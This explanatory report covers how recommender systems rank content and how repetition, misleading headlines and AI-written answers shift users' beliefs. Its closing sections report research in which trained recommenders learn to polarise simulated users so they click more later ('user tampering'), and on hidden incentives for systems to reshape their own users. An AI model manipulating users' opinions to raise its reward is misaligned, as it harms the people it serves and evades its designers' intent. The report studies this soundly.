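# Measuring how recommender systems change users' beliefs over time and what users later regret

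## From a recommendation to a regretted choice

Recommender systems are software that selects and ranks items for each user, usually by predicting how that user will respond. They fill social media feeds, news apps, music and video services and the front pages of online shops. Unlike a search engine, a recommender often works without a query, so the company that runs it has far more control over what appears. Much of what appears is entertainment, but some items make claims about medicine, money or politics, and some of those claims are false or misleading. It is hard to measure how far a feed changes what its users believe over months and years, and how often they later regret what they saw, believed or did as a result.

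In an invented case, a 58-year-old man takes a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol and with it the risk of a heart attack. His legs ache, he watches a video about statins and muscle pain, and over the next six weeks his feed shows him a series of videos that overstate the drug's side effects. He stops taking it. Two years later he has a heart attack, learns from a cardiologist how much the videos exaggerated, and regrets having stopped.

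### How a ranking score works

Most large recommenders share a basic design. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes a deliberately simplified version. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. A fast, rough filter then cuts the remaining items, sometimes billions, to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates that might suit the user. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes a similar system, with one model to find candidates and another to rank them. According to the documentation X (2026) published with the code for its "For You" feed, the candidates are recent posts from accounts the user follows and posts from everywhere else. To find posts from elsewhere, a model turns the user's history and every post into lists of numbers and picks the posts whose numbers best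 match the user's.

A model then estimates how likely the user is to respond to each candidate in particular ways. X's model estimates fifteen probabilities per post, including those of a like, a reply, a repost, a long pause, a block and a report. Arvind Narayanan (2023), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, summarises the method as predicting a user's response from how similar users responded to similar posts. The predictions are based on records of past behaviour. He estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of how they reacted to more than half a million videos.

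The last step combines the predictions into one number per item. A small version of the formula looks like this:

score = w₁ · P(click) + w₂ · (expected watch time)

P(click) is the predicted probability of a click. Expected watch time is the average number of minutes the model predicts the user will watch, counting zero if he doesn't click. The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each prediction counts. Suppose w₁ is 1 and w₂ is 0.5 per minute, and two videos compete for the top of the patient's feed. A cardiologist's plain explanation of statins has a 4% chance of a click, and the patient would watch it for three minutes if he clicked. Its expected watch time is therefore 0.12 minutes, and its score is 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.10. A video called "What statins did to my legs" has a 10% chance of a click, and he would watch it for six minutes if he clicked. Its expected watch time is 0.6 minutes, and its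 score is 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40. The leg video ranks first, and the score doesn't include whether either video is accurate.

People choose the weights, and the choice can matter a lot. According to Narayanan's reconstruction from leaked documents, the score Facebook adopted in 2018 counted a reshare thirty times as much as a like. In 2019 the company found that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation or other harmful material, and in 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5. YouTube ranked videos by clicks until 2012, which led to many clickbait thumbnails, and then switched to watch time. X gives negative weights to blocks, mutes and reports, so a post that seems likely to provoke them ranks lower.

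Outsiders rarely see the weights that platforms give to different kinds of engagement. According to Narayanan (2023), in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, Twitter was the first major platform to publish its engagement formula, but it kept the weights in a separate file because engineers change them often. X's 2026 documentation gives the formula but not the values of the weights. heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*, about an earlier release of the same code, points out that without these values a reader can tell that a reply counts for a post and a block against it, but not how strongly. A platform may not have a single set of weights to publish. According to PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says*, a YouTube director said that weighting varies between people and between devices, with time spent perhaps counting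 for more on a television and a like for more on a phone.

Production systems are also more complicated than the formula. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which draws on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, reports that a full ranking algorithm often has hundreds of extra terms and adjustments, including scores for item quality. Many systems then reorder the list so that one author or topic does not fill it. Some companies want to drop the separate steps. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a single model that generates recommendations directly, which the Chinese video platform Kuaishou tested against its existing multi-stage system. Time spent in the main app rose by 0.01% with the generative model alone and by 0.54% when a further model selected among its outputs. Tencent's *TGR* (2026)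 has the same aim, though its ranking component still scores each item. These designs change the method much more than the goal. Kuaishou, for example, judged its new model by time in the app, video views, likes, follows and comments.

Such measures are usually called engagement. Stray and colleagues define it as user behaviour that occurs in the normal course of using a platform and that someone thinks correlates with value to the user, the platform or another party. Its appeal is partly commercial, since platforms sell users' attention to advertisers. It is also practical, because a platform learns immediately whether a user responded to each item on the screen, whereas nobody has a good way to connect a single ranking decision with its effects on a person a year later.

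### Beliefs, preferences and attitudes

A belief is what a person takes to be true. The patient, for example, comes to believe that statins cripple one in three people who take them. A preference is what a person wants, such as legs that do not ache or more videos from the same channel. An attitude is a person's favour or dislike towards something. The patient might dislike pills or distrust drug companies.

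These can change separately. A good leaflet might correct the patient's figure without changing his distaste for pills, and a month of angry videos might turn him against drug companies without changing his beliefs about what statins do. So a study that finds people growing colder towards a rival political party has measured an attitude, and it gives no direct evidence about whether they now hold more false beliefs. Researchers can also check beliefs about matters of fact against evidence to work out whether a change made the person more or less accurate, which they cannot do for the other two.

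Clicks are a poor guide even to preferences. Stray and colleagues list reasons why behaviour and underlying preference differ, including cognitive biases, missing information and lowered expectations. A click can also be ambiguous. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of someone who likes a picture of a celebrity at the Grammys, perhaps because of the event, the artist or the dress. Researchers can't tell which from the click log, but they can ask in a survey.

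The most important content here is plausible misinformation, which is false or misleading material that an ordinary user cannot tell from sound material at a quick look. This includes true facts arranged to mislead. For example, ten videos might each show someone honestly describing the muscle pain they had while taking statins. Nothing in the videos is false, but together they leave out how often people taking a placebo report the same pain, so a viewer who watches all ten will probably greatly overestimate the risk. A fact-checker who reviews the videos one at a time may find nothing to correct, and honest testimony breaks no platform rule, so moderation lets it through to the candidate stage. Whether misinformation is plausible also depends on the viewer, since a pharmacist might notice the omission at once.

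### Three regrets, and a fourth that is something else

Regret, in the ordinary sense, is a person's later judgement that they would rather not have seen, believed or done something. Users of recommender systems can regret any of these three.

One thing users may regret is the time they spent. At midnight, a user may wish they had slept for the last two hours instead of watching videos. They regret the session as a whole, even if every video in it was accurate and harmless.

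Users can also regret watching a particular item. Narayanan imagines a TikTok user who swipes past a doctor's reminder about flu shots because the doctor does not look like her idea of a medical expert, and lingers on an angry video that she enjoys in the moment and regrets later. She can regret watching it even if she did not believe anything false or act on it.

The patient regrets a decision he based on a false belief, and far more has to happen before this kind of regret can occur. He has to form the belief, act on it, and then discover that it was false, which usually takes a bad outcome or a conversation with someone better informed. If he has the heart attack and still believes the videos, he won't regret the decision, though the harm is the same. A low count of such regrets is therefore weak evidence that little harm occurred. Counting regrets can also overstate harm, because people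 sometimes regret a sound decision that turned out badly.

Which of these a survey can detect depends on when users answer it. YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, counts only videos rated four or five towards what it calls valued watch time, and trains a model on the answers to predict how everyone else would have responded. Facebook has asked users whether a post was worth their time. Questions like these can detect regret about an item or an evening if users feel it soon afterwards. They would have missed the patient's later regret, because he would have given the statin videos five stars during the six weeks he watched them.

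Machine learning has its own technical term "regret", which involves no feeling and no user's judgement. It comes from the study of bandit algorithms, which choose repeatedly among options and learn from the reward each choice brings. After T choices,

regret = Σ (μ* − μₜ), summed over t = 1 to T

where μ* is the average reward of the best available option and μₜ is the average reward of the option the algorithm picked at step t. If the reward is minutes watched, an algorithm that always serves the patient whatever will hold him longest has a regret of zero, however he feels about it two years later.

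Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, propose a measure of regret that falls between the technical and ordinary senses of the word. They study suggestions about where to go, such as a popular restaurant across town that leaves the visitor wishing they had walked to the café nearby. They define regret as the value to the user of the best available activity minus the value of the recommended one, after travel costs. The formula uses the user's welfare instead of the platform's reward, which seems right. But the result is still a calculated loss, which a person can suffer without noticing. Calculating it requires knowing how the alternative would have gone. Uğurel and Yabe note that nobody can observe this in real life, and they run their tests on simulated travellers instead.

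### What anyone can observe

The patient's story has six links, and the evidence for them sits in different hands.

| Link | In the invented case | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The score rewards clicks and minutes watched | The company; outsiders see at most the general form |
| Exposure | Forty statin videos in six weeks | The company, from its logs; the patient remembers a few |
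| Belief | "Statins cripple one user in three" | Nobody, unless someone asks him, ideally before and after |
| Choice | He stops taking the drug | His pharmacy, from missed refills; his doctor, if he mentions it |
| Outcome | A heart attack two years later | His hospital |
| Regret | He wishes he had kept taking the drug | Only the patient, and only once he knows the videos misled him |

The company that holds the exposure log doesn't have the pharmacy's records, and the cardiologist can't see the feed. Any link can also fail to lead to the next. The patient could watch all forty videos and not be persuaded. He could believe them and keep taking the drug because his wife insists. He could stop because of the ache, which he had before he saw any of the videos. Statins also reduce the risk of a heart attack but don't eliminate it, so he might have had one even if he had kept taking the drug.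 The table contains nothing about the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same man under a different feed.

### The basic terms of experiments

Nobody can observe what would have happened to one person with a different feed, but a randomised experiment can estimate it for a group. Researchers randomly assign users to one feed or another. With enough users, the groups start out alike on average in age, health, temperament and everything else, so any later difference too large to be chance must come from the feed. Platforms constantly run such experiments, called A/B tests, but most are short. Cunningham and colleagues report that tests typically last one to two weeks for deciding whether to launch a feature and six to twelve months for judging a team's work, and even a year-long test would end well before the patient's heart attack.

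People do not always keep the feed they were randomly assigned. Suppose researchers assign 1,000 users to a feed with fewer health rumours and leave the feeds of another 1,000 unchanged, and 600 of those with the new feed switch it off on the first day. The intention-to-treat effect is the average difference between the two full groups of 1,000, including the 600 who switched. If the new feed cuts the share who believe a false claim by ten percentage points among the 400 who keep it, and has no effect on the other 600, the intention-to-treat effect is a cut of four percentage points. The 400 who kept the feed probably differ from those who dropped it. They may have been more careful about health news to begin with, for example, so comparing only them with the control group would lose the balance that random assignment created.

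Studies also measure their outcomes on different scales. The standard deviation (s.d.), which is the typical spread of an outcome across people, gives them a common unit. Cunningham and colleagues cite an experiment in which Twitter users said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see more of that type. Their answers were 0.18 s.d. lower for political tweets. If the answers followed a bell curve, a drop of that size would move an answer from the 50th percentile to about the 43rd.

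Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes seldom move attitude measures far enough for a typical platform experiment to detect. But a small average effect can include large changes in a few users, which matters for cases like the patient's. If a feed shifted one user in a hundred by two standard deviations and left the other 99 unchanged, the average effect would be 0.02 standard deviations, and most experiments would miss it.

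## How plausible falsehoods change beliefs and choices

The patient in the invented case saw forty videos about statins in six weeks, and most of them made roughly the same claim. Hearing a claim again makes it seem truer, even without new evidence. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect.

### Repetition

Hasher and colleagues first demonstrated the effect in the 1970s. *That’s just like, your opinion, man* reports that they asked people to judge true and false statements, such as the false claim that divorce occurs only in technically advanced societies. Two and four weeks later, they asked the same people to judge a mix of old and new statements. People judged the repeated statements more valid than the new ones, whether the statements were true or false. Later experiments found the same for rumours, product claims, fake news and health information, according to *A psychometrics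 of individual differences in the truth effect*.

Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, followed the effect for a month. They used 128 trivia statements whose truth a pilot group of British adults could not judge, for example "A galactic year takes 2500 terrestrial years" (false). Participants first sorted 64 of the statements by topic, which required reading them but not judging whether they were true. They then rated 16 of those statements and 16 new ones from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true). They rated fresh sets of 32 after a day, a week and a month. The analysis covers 567 people, 507 of whom gave usable ratings in the last round.

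| Time since first reading | Repeated statements | New statements | Gap | Participants who rated repeats higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 4.12 | 0.68 | 75% |
| 1 day | 4.53 | 4.14 | 0.39 | 72% |
| 1 week | 4.41 | 4.14 | 0.27 | 71% |
| 1 month | 4.28 | 4.14 | 0.14 | 61% |

After a month, the gap was about a fifth of its original size. The remaining effect was small, but it came from reading a line of trivia once, and a feed can repeat a claim every day. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people statements up to 27 times and found that perceived truth rose with the number of repetitions.

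The usual explanation for why repetition makes a statement more believable is fluency, meaning that the statement is easier to process the second time and people take that ease as a sign of truth. This is often a reasonable shortcut, since most of what people read is true, but it also makes repeated falsehoods seem truer. Knowing the subject seems to offer little protection against this effect.

Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, they estimated that repetition raises truth ratings by an average of 0.37 standard deviations. If ratings followed a bell curve, that would move a statement from the 50th percentile to about the 64th. For news headlines, the average was only 0.17. Ye and colleagues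 suggest that many headline experiments used items people could already recognise as true or false, and that the look of a social media post may make readers more sceptical. Plausible misinformation is harder to recognise, so its effect may be closer to the 0.41 they found for ordinary statements. However, nearly all of this research uses trivia, and Henderson and colleagues caution that their result may not apply to subjects people hold strong beliefs about.

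When experimenters asked participants to judge truth at the first encounter, the later effect was 0.10, compared with 0.47 when participants just read or listened. Scrolling through a feed is surely closer to just reading. The protection from judging truth also seems to wear off after about two days. Ye and colleagues found no significant difference between exact repeats and paraphrases, although only 16 of their 366 effect sizes came from paraphrases. Forty videos in which forty different people make the same claim could therefore work like repetitions of one statement.

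The meta-analysis does not show the steady fading that Henderson and colleagues found. But it compares delays using studies with different people and materials, while Henderson and colleagues tested the same people at each delay and registered their analysis in advance. Their result is probably the better guide to how the effect of one exposure fades.

### True headlines that mislead

The harm a claim does across a population also depends on how many people see it. In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated how persuasive stories about COVID-19 vaccines on Facebook were and how often they were viewed. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes the method. In randomised experiments, the researchers showed thousands of survey participants headlines from a set of 130 and measured how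 each headline changed their intention to get vaccinated. Other participants rated the headlines on plausibility, political leaning and other attributes. The only attribute that reliably predicted the effect was how strongly a headline suggested that the vaccine harms health. The researchers used such ratings and a language-processing model to predict the effect of 13,206 widely viewed links, then combined the predictions with Facebook's view counts from January to March 2021.

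In simplified form, the calculation is

change in intention per user = Σ (viewsᵢ × effect per viewᵢ) ÷ number of users

where i runs over the links. The figures in CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* are enough to check part of it. Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation got 8.7 million views, and Facebook had about 233 million US users, so the average user saw 0.037 flagged links. In the experiments, false claims about the vaccine lowered intentions by 1.5 percentage points. Multiplying the two gives a drop of about 0.06 points per user, close to the published estimate of 0.05.

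Unflagged links that cast doubt on the vaccine were less persuasive per view than flagged ones, but people viewed them hundreds of millions of times. The estimated drop from unflagged links was 2.28 points per user, 46 times the drop from flagged links. One *Chicago Tribune* headline, "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine", got 54.9 million views, or 0.24 per user. If each view had an effect of only 0.2 points, that headline alone would have matched all the flagged links combined. The article said the cause of death was uncertain, but most people who see a headline on social media probably never open the article.

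The 46-fold difference is large enough that even sizable errors in the estimates wouldn't erase it. The 2.28-point figure is less certain because it depends on the assumptions that a headline has the same effect in a busy feed as in a survey and that the effects of many headlines add up. If the tenth alarming story affects a reader less than the first did, the true total is smaller. Allen, Watts and Rand also measured intentions, so their results don't show what readers came to believe. One reader of the *Tribune* headline may have concluded that the vaccine killed the doctor, which nobody had established, while another may have decided to wait for the investigation.

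The view counts also combine what Facebook's ranking showed people with what friends and followed pages shared. Simulations can isolate the recommender's effect, but only under assumptions about how people share. Pathak, Spezzano and Pera (2023) simulated how false stories spread on Twitter in *Understanding the Contribution of Recommendation Algorithms on Misinformation Recommendation and Misinformation Dissemination*, and found that recommenders based on popularity or on social connections contributed most to the spread.

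### Learning from a curated sample

A skewed sample of accurate items can also lead people to false conclusions. Bahg, Sloutsky and Turner (2025) tested this in *Algorithmic personalization of information can cause inaccurate generalization and overconfidence*, using invented creatures so that participants would have no prior beliefs about them. The 346 participants learned to sort crystal-like aliens into categories, according to TUN's *New Study Reveals How Personalized Algorithms Impair Learning and Skew Reality*.

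The aliens belonged to eight categories, and each alien had six features. Over 128 rounds, participants in the control group saw every category equally often and looked at all six features. Another group chose which features to look at, without personalisation. For three other groups, an algorithm chose the next alien, and for one of these it also revealed the features in the order the participant had tended to favour.

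The algorithm was a stripped-down version of the YouTube system that Covington, Adams and Sargin described in 2016. For each feature it kept an estimate of how likely the participant was to look:

probability of looking = (1 + rounds in which the participant looked) ÷ (2 + rounds so far)

The algorithm's estimate of the probability that a participant would look at a given feature started at one half. If the participant looked at that feature in nine of the first ten rounds, the estimate rose to 10/12, or 0.83. The algorithm used these estimates to predict how many features the participant would look at on each of 32 aliens. It then drew the next alien at random from the twelve with the highest predictions, favouring those with higher predictions. The number of features inspected was the equivalent of watch time. All three personalised groups saw a less even mix of categories than the control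 group, although Bahg and colleagues had not instructed the algorithm to narrow what people saw. Participants in the personalised groups also tended to concentrate on fewer features, especially in two of the three groups.

As a result, learners in the personalised conditions formed inaccurate ideas of the categories and reported inflated confidence, according to the paper's conclusion, quoted in The Debrief. Bahg told TUN that the learners were more confident when they were wrong than when they were right. This looks a lot like the problem with the ten honest testimonies about muscle pain, since a viewer who has seen only those cannot notice what is missing.

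Still, participants in a short experiment about aliens can't consult an expert, such as a pharmacist, and lose nothing by being wrong. People may also become more careful when they know that someone has filtered what they see. In *When Personalization Backfires*, Zhong and Deng showed 200 people identical product reviews, but told some that the reviews were a general summary and others that they were selected to match their preferences. The second group was less confident in their decisions, apparently because they wondered what the selection had left out.

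In *Personalization, Algorithmic Dependence, and Learning*, Rafieian and Zuo study how relying on a recommender affects what people learn about their own tastes. They simulate two kinds of film viewer, one who chooses alone and one who follows the recommender. Both start out unsure of what they like and revise their guesses after each film. The simulation uses MovieLens, a public set of film ratings. For each of a small group of people who had rated many films, Rafieian and Zuo set aside 20 of those films so they could check each simulated choice against the person's actual rating.

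Viewers who followed the recommender ended up with better films than those who chose independently. The recommender outperformed even simulated viewers who knew their own tastes perfectly, because it had information about the films that viewers could get only by watching them. Relying on it was therefore rational, but followers learned less about what they liked and would have chosen worse than the independent viewers without it. Making the recommender unavailable at random for a small share of the time restored nearly all of the learning and reduced enjoyment only slightly.

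These results concern preferences and may not apply directly to beliefs. Someone who accepts a false claim about a drug may not find out for years, whereas someone who picks a bad film knows by the end of the evening. Relying on a recommender for facts could therefore be riskier than relying on it for entertainment, though Rafieian and Zuo did not test this.

### What corrections leave behind

Corrections help, but people often keep using a claim in their reasoning after they have accepted that it is false, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In a classic experimental design, people read reports about a warehouse fire. They first read that a storeroom held paint and gas cylinders, and later that it was empty. Many remember the correction but still mention the paint when they explain the smoke. They do this less if the correction includes another cause, such as arson.

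The patient might be in the same position after talking to his cardiologist. He accepts that the videos exaggerated, but his legs still ache, and the statin is the only explanation he has. The cardiologist would probably do better to tell him what else could be causing the pain than just to say the figure was wrong.

Some results on repetition look more encouraging. Ye and colleagues found that when experimenters indicated that a statement was false, repetition on average made people rate it as less true than a new statement, by 0.18 standard deviations. The effect seemed to depend on the kind of signal. Feedback some time after the statement had the largest effect, a reversal of 1.12 standard deviations, though that estimate rests on seven effect sizes. Simple "false" labels had no reliable effect across five effect sizes, and general warnings that some statements might be false made no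 detectable difference. But these experiments measure how true people think a statement is, while the warehouse experiments measure how people reason afterwards. Someone could rate "the storeroom contained paint" as false and still mention the paint when asked about the smoke.

Plausible misinformation is also difficult to correct because it may contain no false statement. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024) gives an example from Allen. The most popular story on Facebook before the 2020 US election was about military ballots found in the trash. The story was true, but the headline did not mention that there were only nine ballots, seven of them for Donald Trump. A fact-checker would have to correct the scale that the headline implied.

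### From belief to choice

Allen told MIT Sloan that little research shows that exposure to misinformation causes harm. Most earlier work on vaccines had found only correlations, for example between refusing a vaccine and sharing misinformation about it. People who already distrust vaccines are more likely to do both, so a correlation would appear even if the posts persuaded nobody.

Allen's own study comes closer because it randomly assigned the headlines, but it measured what people said they intended to do. She gave Penn Engineering a "back-of-the-envelope estimate" that about 3 million more people might have been vaccinated had they not seen the sceptical content. A drop of 2.28 points in intentions across 233 million users comes to about 5.3 million people, so her estimate in effect treats a little over half of the lost intentions as lost vaccinations. To find the real proportion, researchers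 would have to match what individual people saw with their vaccination records.

People's behaviour can differ from their intentions. Someone frightened by a headline might still get vaccinated because an employer requires it, and someone who fully intends to go might never make the appointment. The type of decision probably matters too. A vaccination happens on one day, so even a brief worry around that time can prevent it. Taking a statin is a daily habit, so a worry that fades within a month might lead the patient to miss only a few doses. Something would have to sustain the belief for him to stop for two years, such as more videos or his own aching legs.

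### How rare is outright misinformation?

One objection is that most people rarely see false stories. In Allen, Watts and Rand's data, flagged links drew 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views of vaccine-related links, and websites rated low in credibility drew 5.1%. Even if each of the 8.7 million flagged views had come from a different person, fewer than 4% of Facebook's US users would have seen one of those links in three months. Allen told Penn Engineering that fake news is a "minuscule percentage" of the stories people come across, and that most people see either mainstream news or no news at all. Sharing is also uneven. Pathak and colleagues cite research on Facebook in which older people and people on the political right were more likely to share false stories, though most of the stories the researchers tracked favoured Trump.

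This is strong evidence that flagged falsehoods did little to change the average American's view of vaccines, but weaker evidence about how they affected the people who saw them. If 4% of users accounted for the whole estimated effect, their intentions would have dropped by more than a percentage point on average, and heavily exposed people might have changed much more.

The low figure of 0.3% also partly reflects Facebook's own moderation. According to EurekAlert!, flagging and debunking by fact-checkers had curbed the impact of conspicuous vaccine misinformation, so the share could have been higher without them. The figure excludes both false claims that fact-checkers never reviewed and the *Tribune* headline, which got more than six times as many views as all the flagged links combined.

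### Answers and explanations written by AI

Language models, the software behind chatbots, are a newer source of plausible falsehoods. They can write fluent, detailed text about a false claim as easily as about a true one, and search engines now show such text directly to users.

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested which features of an AI answer change people's beliefs. The 304 US participants used a slider to rate how likely a factual claim was to be true, or how far they agreed with an opinion. They then read an AI response and rated the claim or opinion again. The responses gave either a little or a lot of supporting detail, such as statistics and named sources, and their tone of confidence was low, medium or high. Participants had to take a side because the slider could not rest at 50%. The researchers could therefore count how many people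 switched sides and measure smaller changes in how sure they were.

Detailed answers in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs most. Very confident answers also moved the slider but made fewer people switch sides. If the same holds for wrong answers, an error with sources and a "probably" may be more persuasive than a blunt assertion, and harder to spot. Participants moved their sliders right after reading, so the experiment does not show how long the changes lasted.

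Wu and colleagues summarise other experiments, by Danry and colleagues, that directly tested AI explanations presenting false claims as true or true claims as false. These explanations were more persuasive than accurate ones, and they raised belief in misinformation and lowered belief in accurate information. Wu and colleagues also cite evidence that detailed AI text can help, from Costello and colleagues, who found that a chatbot offering tailored counterarguments could help people give up conspiracy theories.

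People may not notice when a faulty system has influenced them. In an experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants worked with an accurate algorithm and a biased one, and reported that the accurate one had influenced them more. But the biased algorithm had increased their bias by as much as the accurate one had increased their accuracy.

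## Why optimising for engagement can reward changing the user

The statin videos led the patient to believe that his pills were crippling him, which made him more likely to watch more videos about statins. If a recommender's objective counts that later viewing, an item that changes the user can score higher than one that fits his current beliefs and interests.

### The user as part of the loop

Let uₜ be the user's state at step t, meaning everything about the user that affects how they respond, including their beliefs, tastes, mood and physical condition. The recommender shows the user an item aₜ, and their response, such as watching for six minutes, produces a reward rₜ. The user's next state, uₜ₊₁, depends on uₜ, the item, and whatever else happened to them in the meantime. An induced shift is any part of the change in state that comes from the recommender's choice of items.

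The recommender has no access to uₜ, only to a log of responses, and two users with identical logs can be in different states.

A short-sighted recommender picks the item with the highest expected reward now:

choose aₜ to maximise E[rₜ]

A far-sighted one maximises a sum over a horizon of H steps:

choose aₜ, aₜ₊₁, … to maximise E[rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + γ²·rₜ₊₂ + …], with H terms in all

E means the expected value, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains systems to maximise sums like this. The user's next state doesn't affect the short-sighted objective, but it affects every term after the first in the far-sighted one.

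The score that put the leg video at the top of the patient's feed considered only short-term engagement. Some deployed systems also optimise for longer-term engagement. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes one that Pinterest uses in several parts of its service. It adds rewards for deeper engagement in a session and for when people start using the site for things beyond their established interests. In A/B tests, it improved measures of engagement and retention. Rewarding new interests means rewarding a change in the user, though the change is probably harmless in most cases, such as when a keen cook starts saving gardening ideas.

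### When conversion pays

Suppose a neutral item earns a reward of 0.5 at each step. A sensational item earns only 0.3, but each showing has a 50% chance of converting the user into someone who yields 0.8 per step from then on. If Sₙ is the expected total from showing sensational items for n steps, then

Sₙ = 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8(n − 1) + 0.5 × Sₙ₋₁, with S₀ = 0

The 0.3 comes from the first step. Half the time the user converts and yields 0.8 on each of the remaining n − 1 steps. Otherwise he is unchanged, and the recommender starts again with one fewer step.

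| Horizon (steps) | Neutral items | Sensational items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.525 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 3.03 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 7.00 |

Showing one sensational item lowers engagement by 0.2 now. With probability one half, it raises engagement by 0.3 per later step, an average gain of 0.15, so the expected gain exceeds the initial loss after two later steps. If there is no fixed horizon and future engagement is discounted by a factor γ per step, showing sensational items gives higher expected total engagement when γ is above about 0.57.

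A 50% chance that one item converts a user is absurdly high. But even if the chance is 1%, the sensational item makes up for its initial loss in expected clicks after 67 more items. Narayanan's estimate for TikTok implies roughly 340 videos an hour, so that would take about twelve minutes. The conversion would have to last that long. The training process would also have to detect a very small advantage among all the other reasons people click, which is much harder.

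This can happen without anyone at the company intending it or knowing that users can convert. The engineers set engagement as the reward, and an algorithm that tries both kinds of item learns that one produces more engagement over ten steps. Optimising for engagement can also lead to good changes. For example, recommending a dull first guitar lesson might increase total engagement if enough of the people who sit through it become keen players.

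### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call it user tampering when a recommender manipulates users' opinions as part of a policy that maximises long-term engagement. They analyse it with a causal influence diagram, a chart whose arrows run from each decision to the things it affects. The designers intend the system to earn reward by making recommendations that users respond well to. The system can also earn reward by changing users' opinions so that they respond better to later recommendations. If it can raise its expected reward this way, it can learn to tamper.

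A system that could learn to tamper may still not do it. Kasirzadeh and Evans define when one does by comparing the policy it learned with the policy that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' preferences. The system exploits tampering if the two policies recommend different items in any situation.

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested the idea on five simulated users, who each received 30 political articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The "strong left" user, for example, started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Articles from the opposing side made users more partisan, raising their chance of clicking on their own side's articles up to a cap of 75%. They based this effect, in simplified form, on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views on social media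 can increase polarization.

They then trained a recommender with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation. With left-wing users, it learned to show centrist and left-wing articles for roughly the first quarter of the session, which revealed the user's leanings. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing articles, which these users seldom clicked on. In the second half it showed left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed the centrist, whom it could not polarise, articles that matched his existing tastes. It followed the same three phases with partisan users it had not been trained on.

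Showing the strong-left user eight right-wing articles instead of left-wing ones loses about 2.4 expected clicks. If those articles moved him to the cap, the next fifteen left-wing articles would bring in 11.25 expected clicks instead of 6.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also ran a simpler recommender, which picked sources at random for the first ten articles and then stuck with whichever had done best. It got about as much engagement as the tampering policy. They find this worrying because training produced a tampering policy every time they repeated it, even though a less manipulative one would have done almost as well. Because the two recommenders got similar engagement, nobody could have identified the tampering system from its engagement figures alone.

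The simulation shows that an ordinary learning algorithm can find and use a way to change people if one exists. It doesn't show that real users can be changed this way, because Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into it. They acknowledge that the setting is highly abstract, and they chose a simpler form of Q-learning than industry uses because it is guaranteed to converge on the best policy. They also use "preferences", "opinions" and "beliefs" interchangeably, but only a set of click probabilities changes in the simulation, so nothing in it corresponds to the patient's mistaken figure of one in three.

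### Hidden incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that it is harder than it sounds to make a system so short-sighted that it gains nothing from changing its users. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. For example, a recommender judged on how accurately it predicts clicks can improve its score by making better predictions or by ending up with users who are easier to predict. Its users can become easier to predict because their interests change or because the less predictable ones leave.

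A system has an incentive to cause such a shift whenever the shift would improve its performance. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive hidden if the learning algorithm would not learn to act on it, even with unlimited training. They worry that changing the training method can make the system learn to act on a hidden incentive, even if the stated objective stays the same.

One of their tests has the same structure as the conversion example. At each step, an algorithm chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating reduces the immediate reward by 0.5 and adds 1 to the reward at the next step. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so the algorithm should always defect, and a plain learning algorithm did. They then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a learner and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. Copies that had been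 cooperating tended to have higher rewards when compared, so they spread, and large populations often ended up cooperating. Even without population-based training, Q-learning failed to learn to defect in three of five runs. It mostly repeated its previous choice, so it tended to be cooperating when it received the reward for having cooperated a step earlier.

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender. Showing a topic at the top of the page to one type of user always increased that type's interest in it, and how often users came back depended on how much the top article interested them. Population-based training produced accurate predictions sooner than plain training, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the audience had usually collapsed to a single type of user. The paper stresses that some shift occurs in this environment "by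 construction", and that its finding is that population-based training increased the shift. This increase depended on the system's accuracy, and below 60% accuracy population-based training caused less shift than plain training did.

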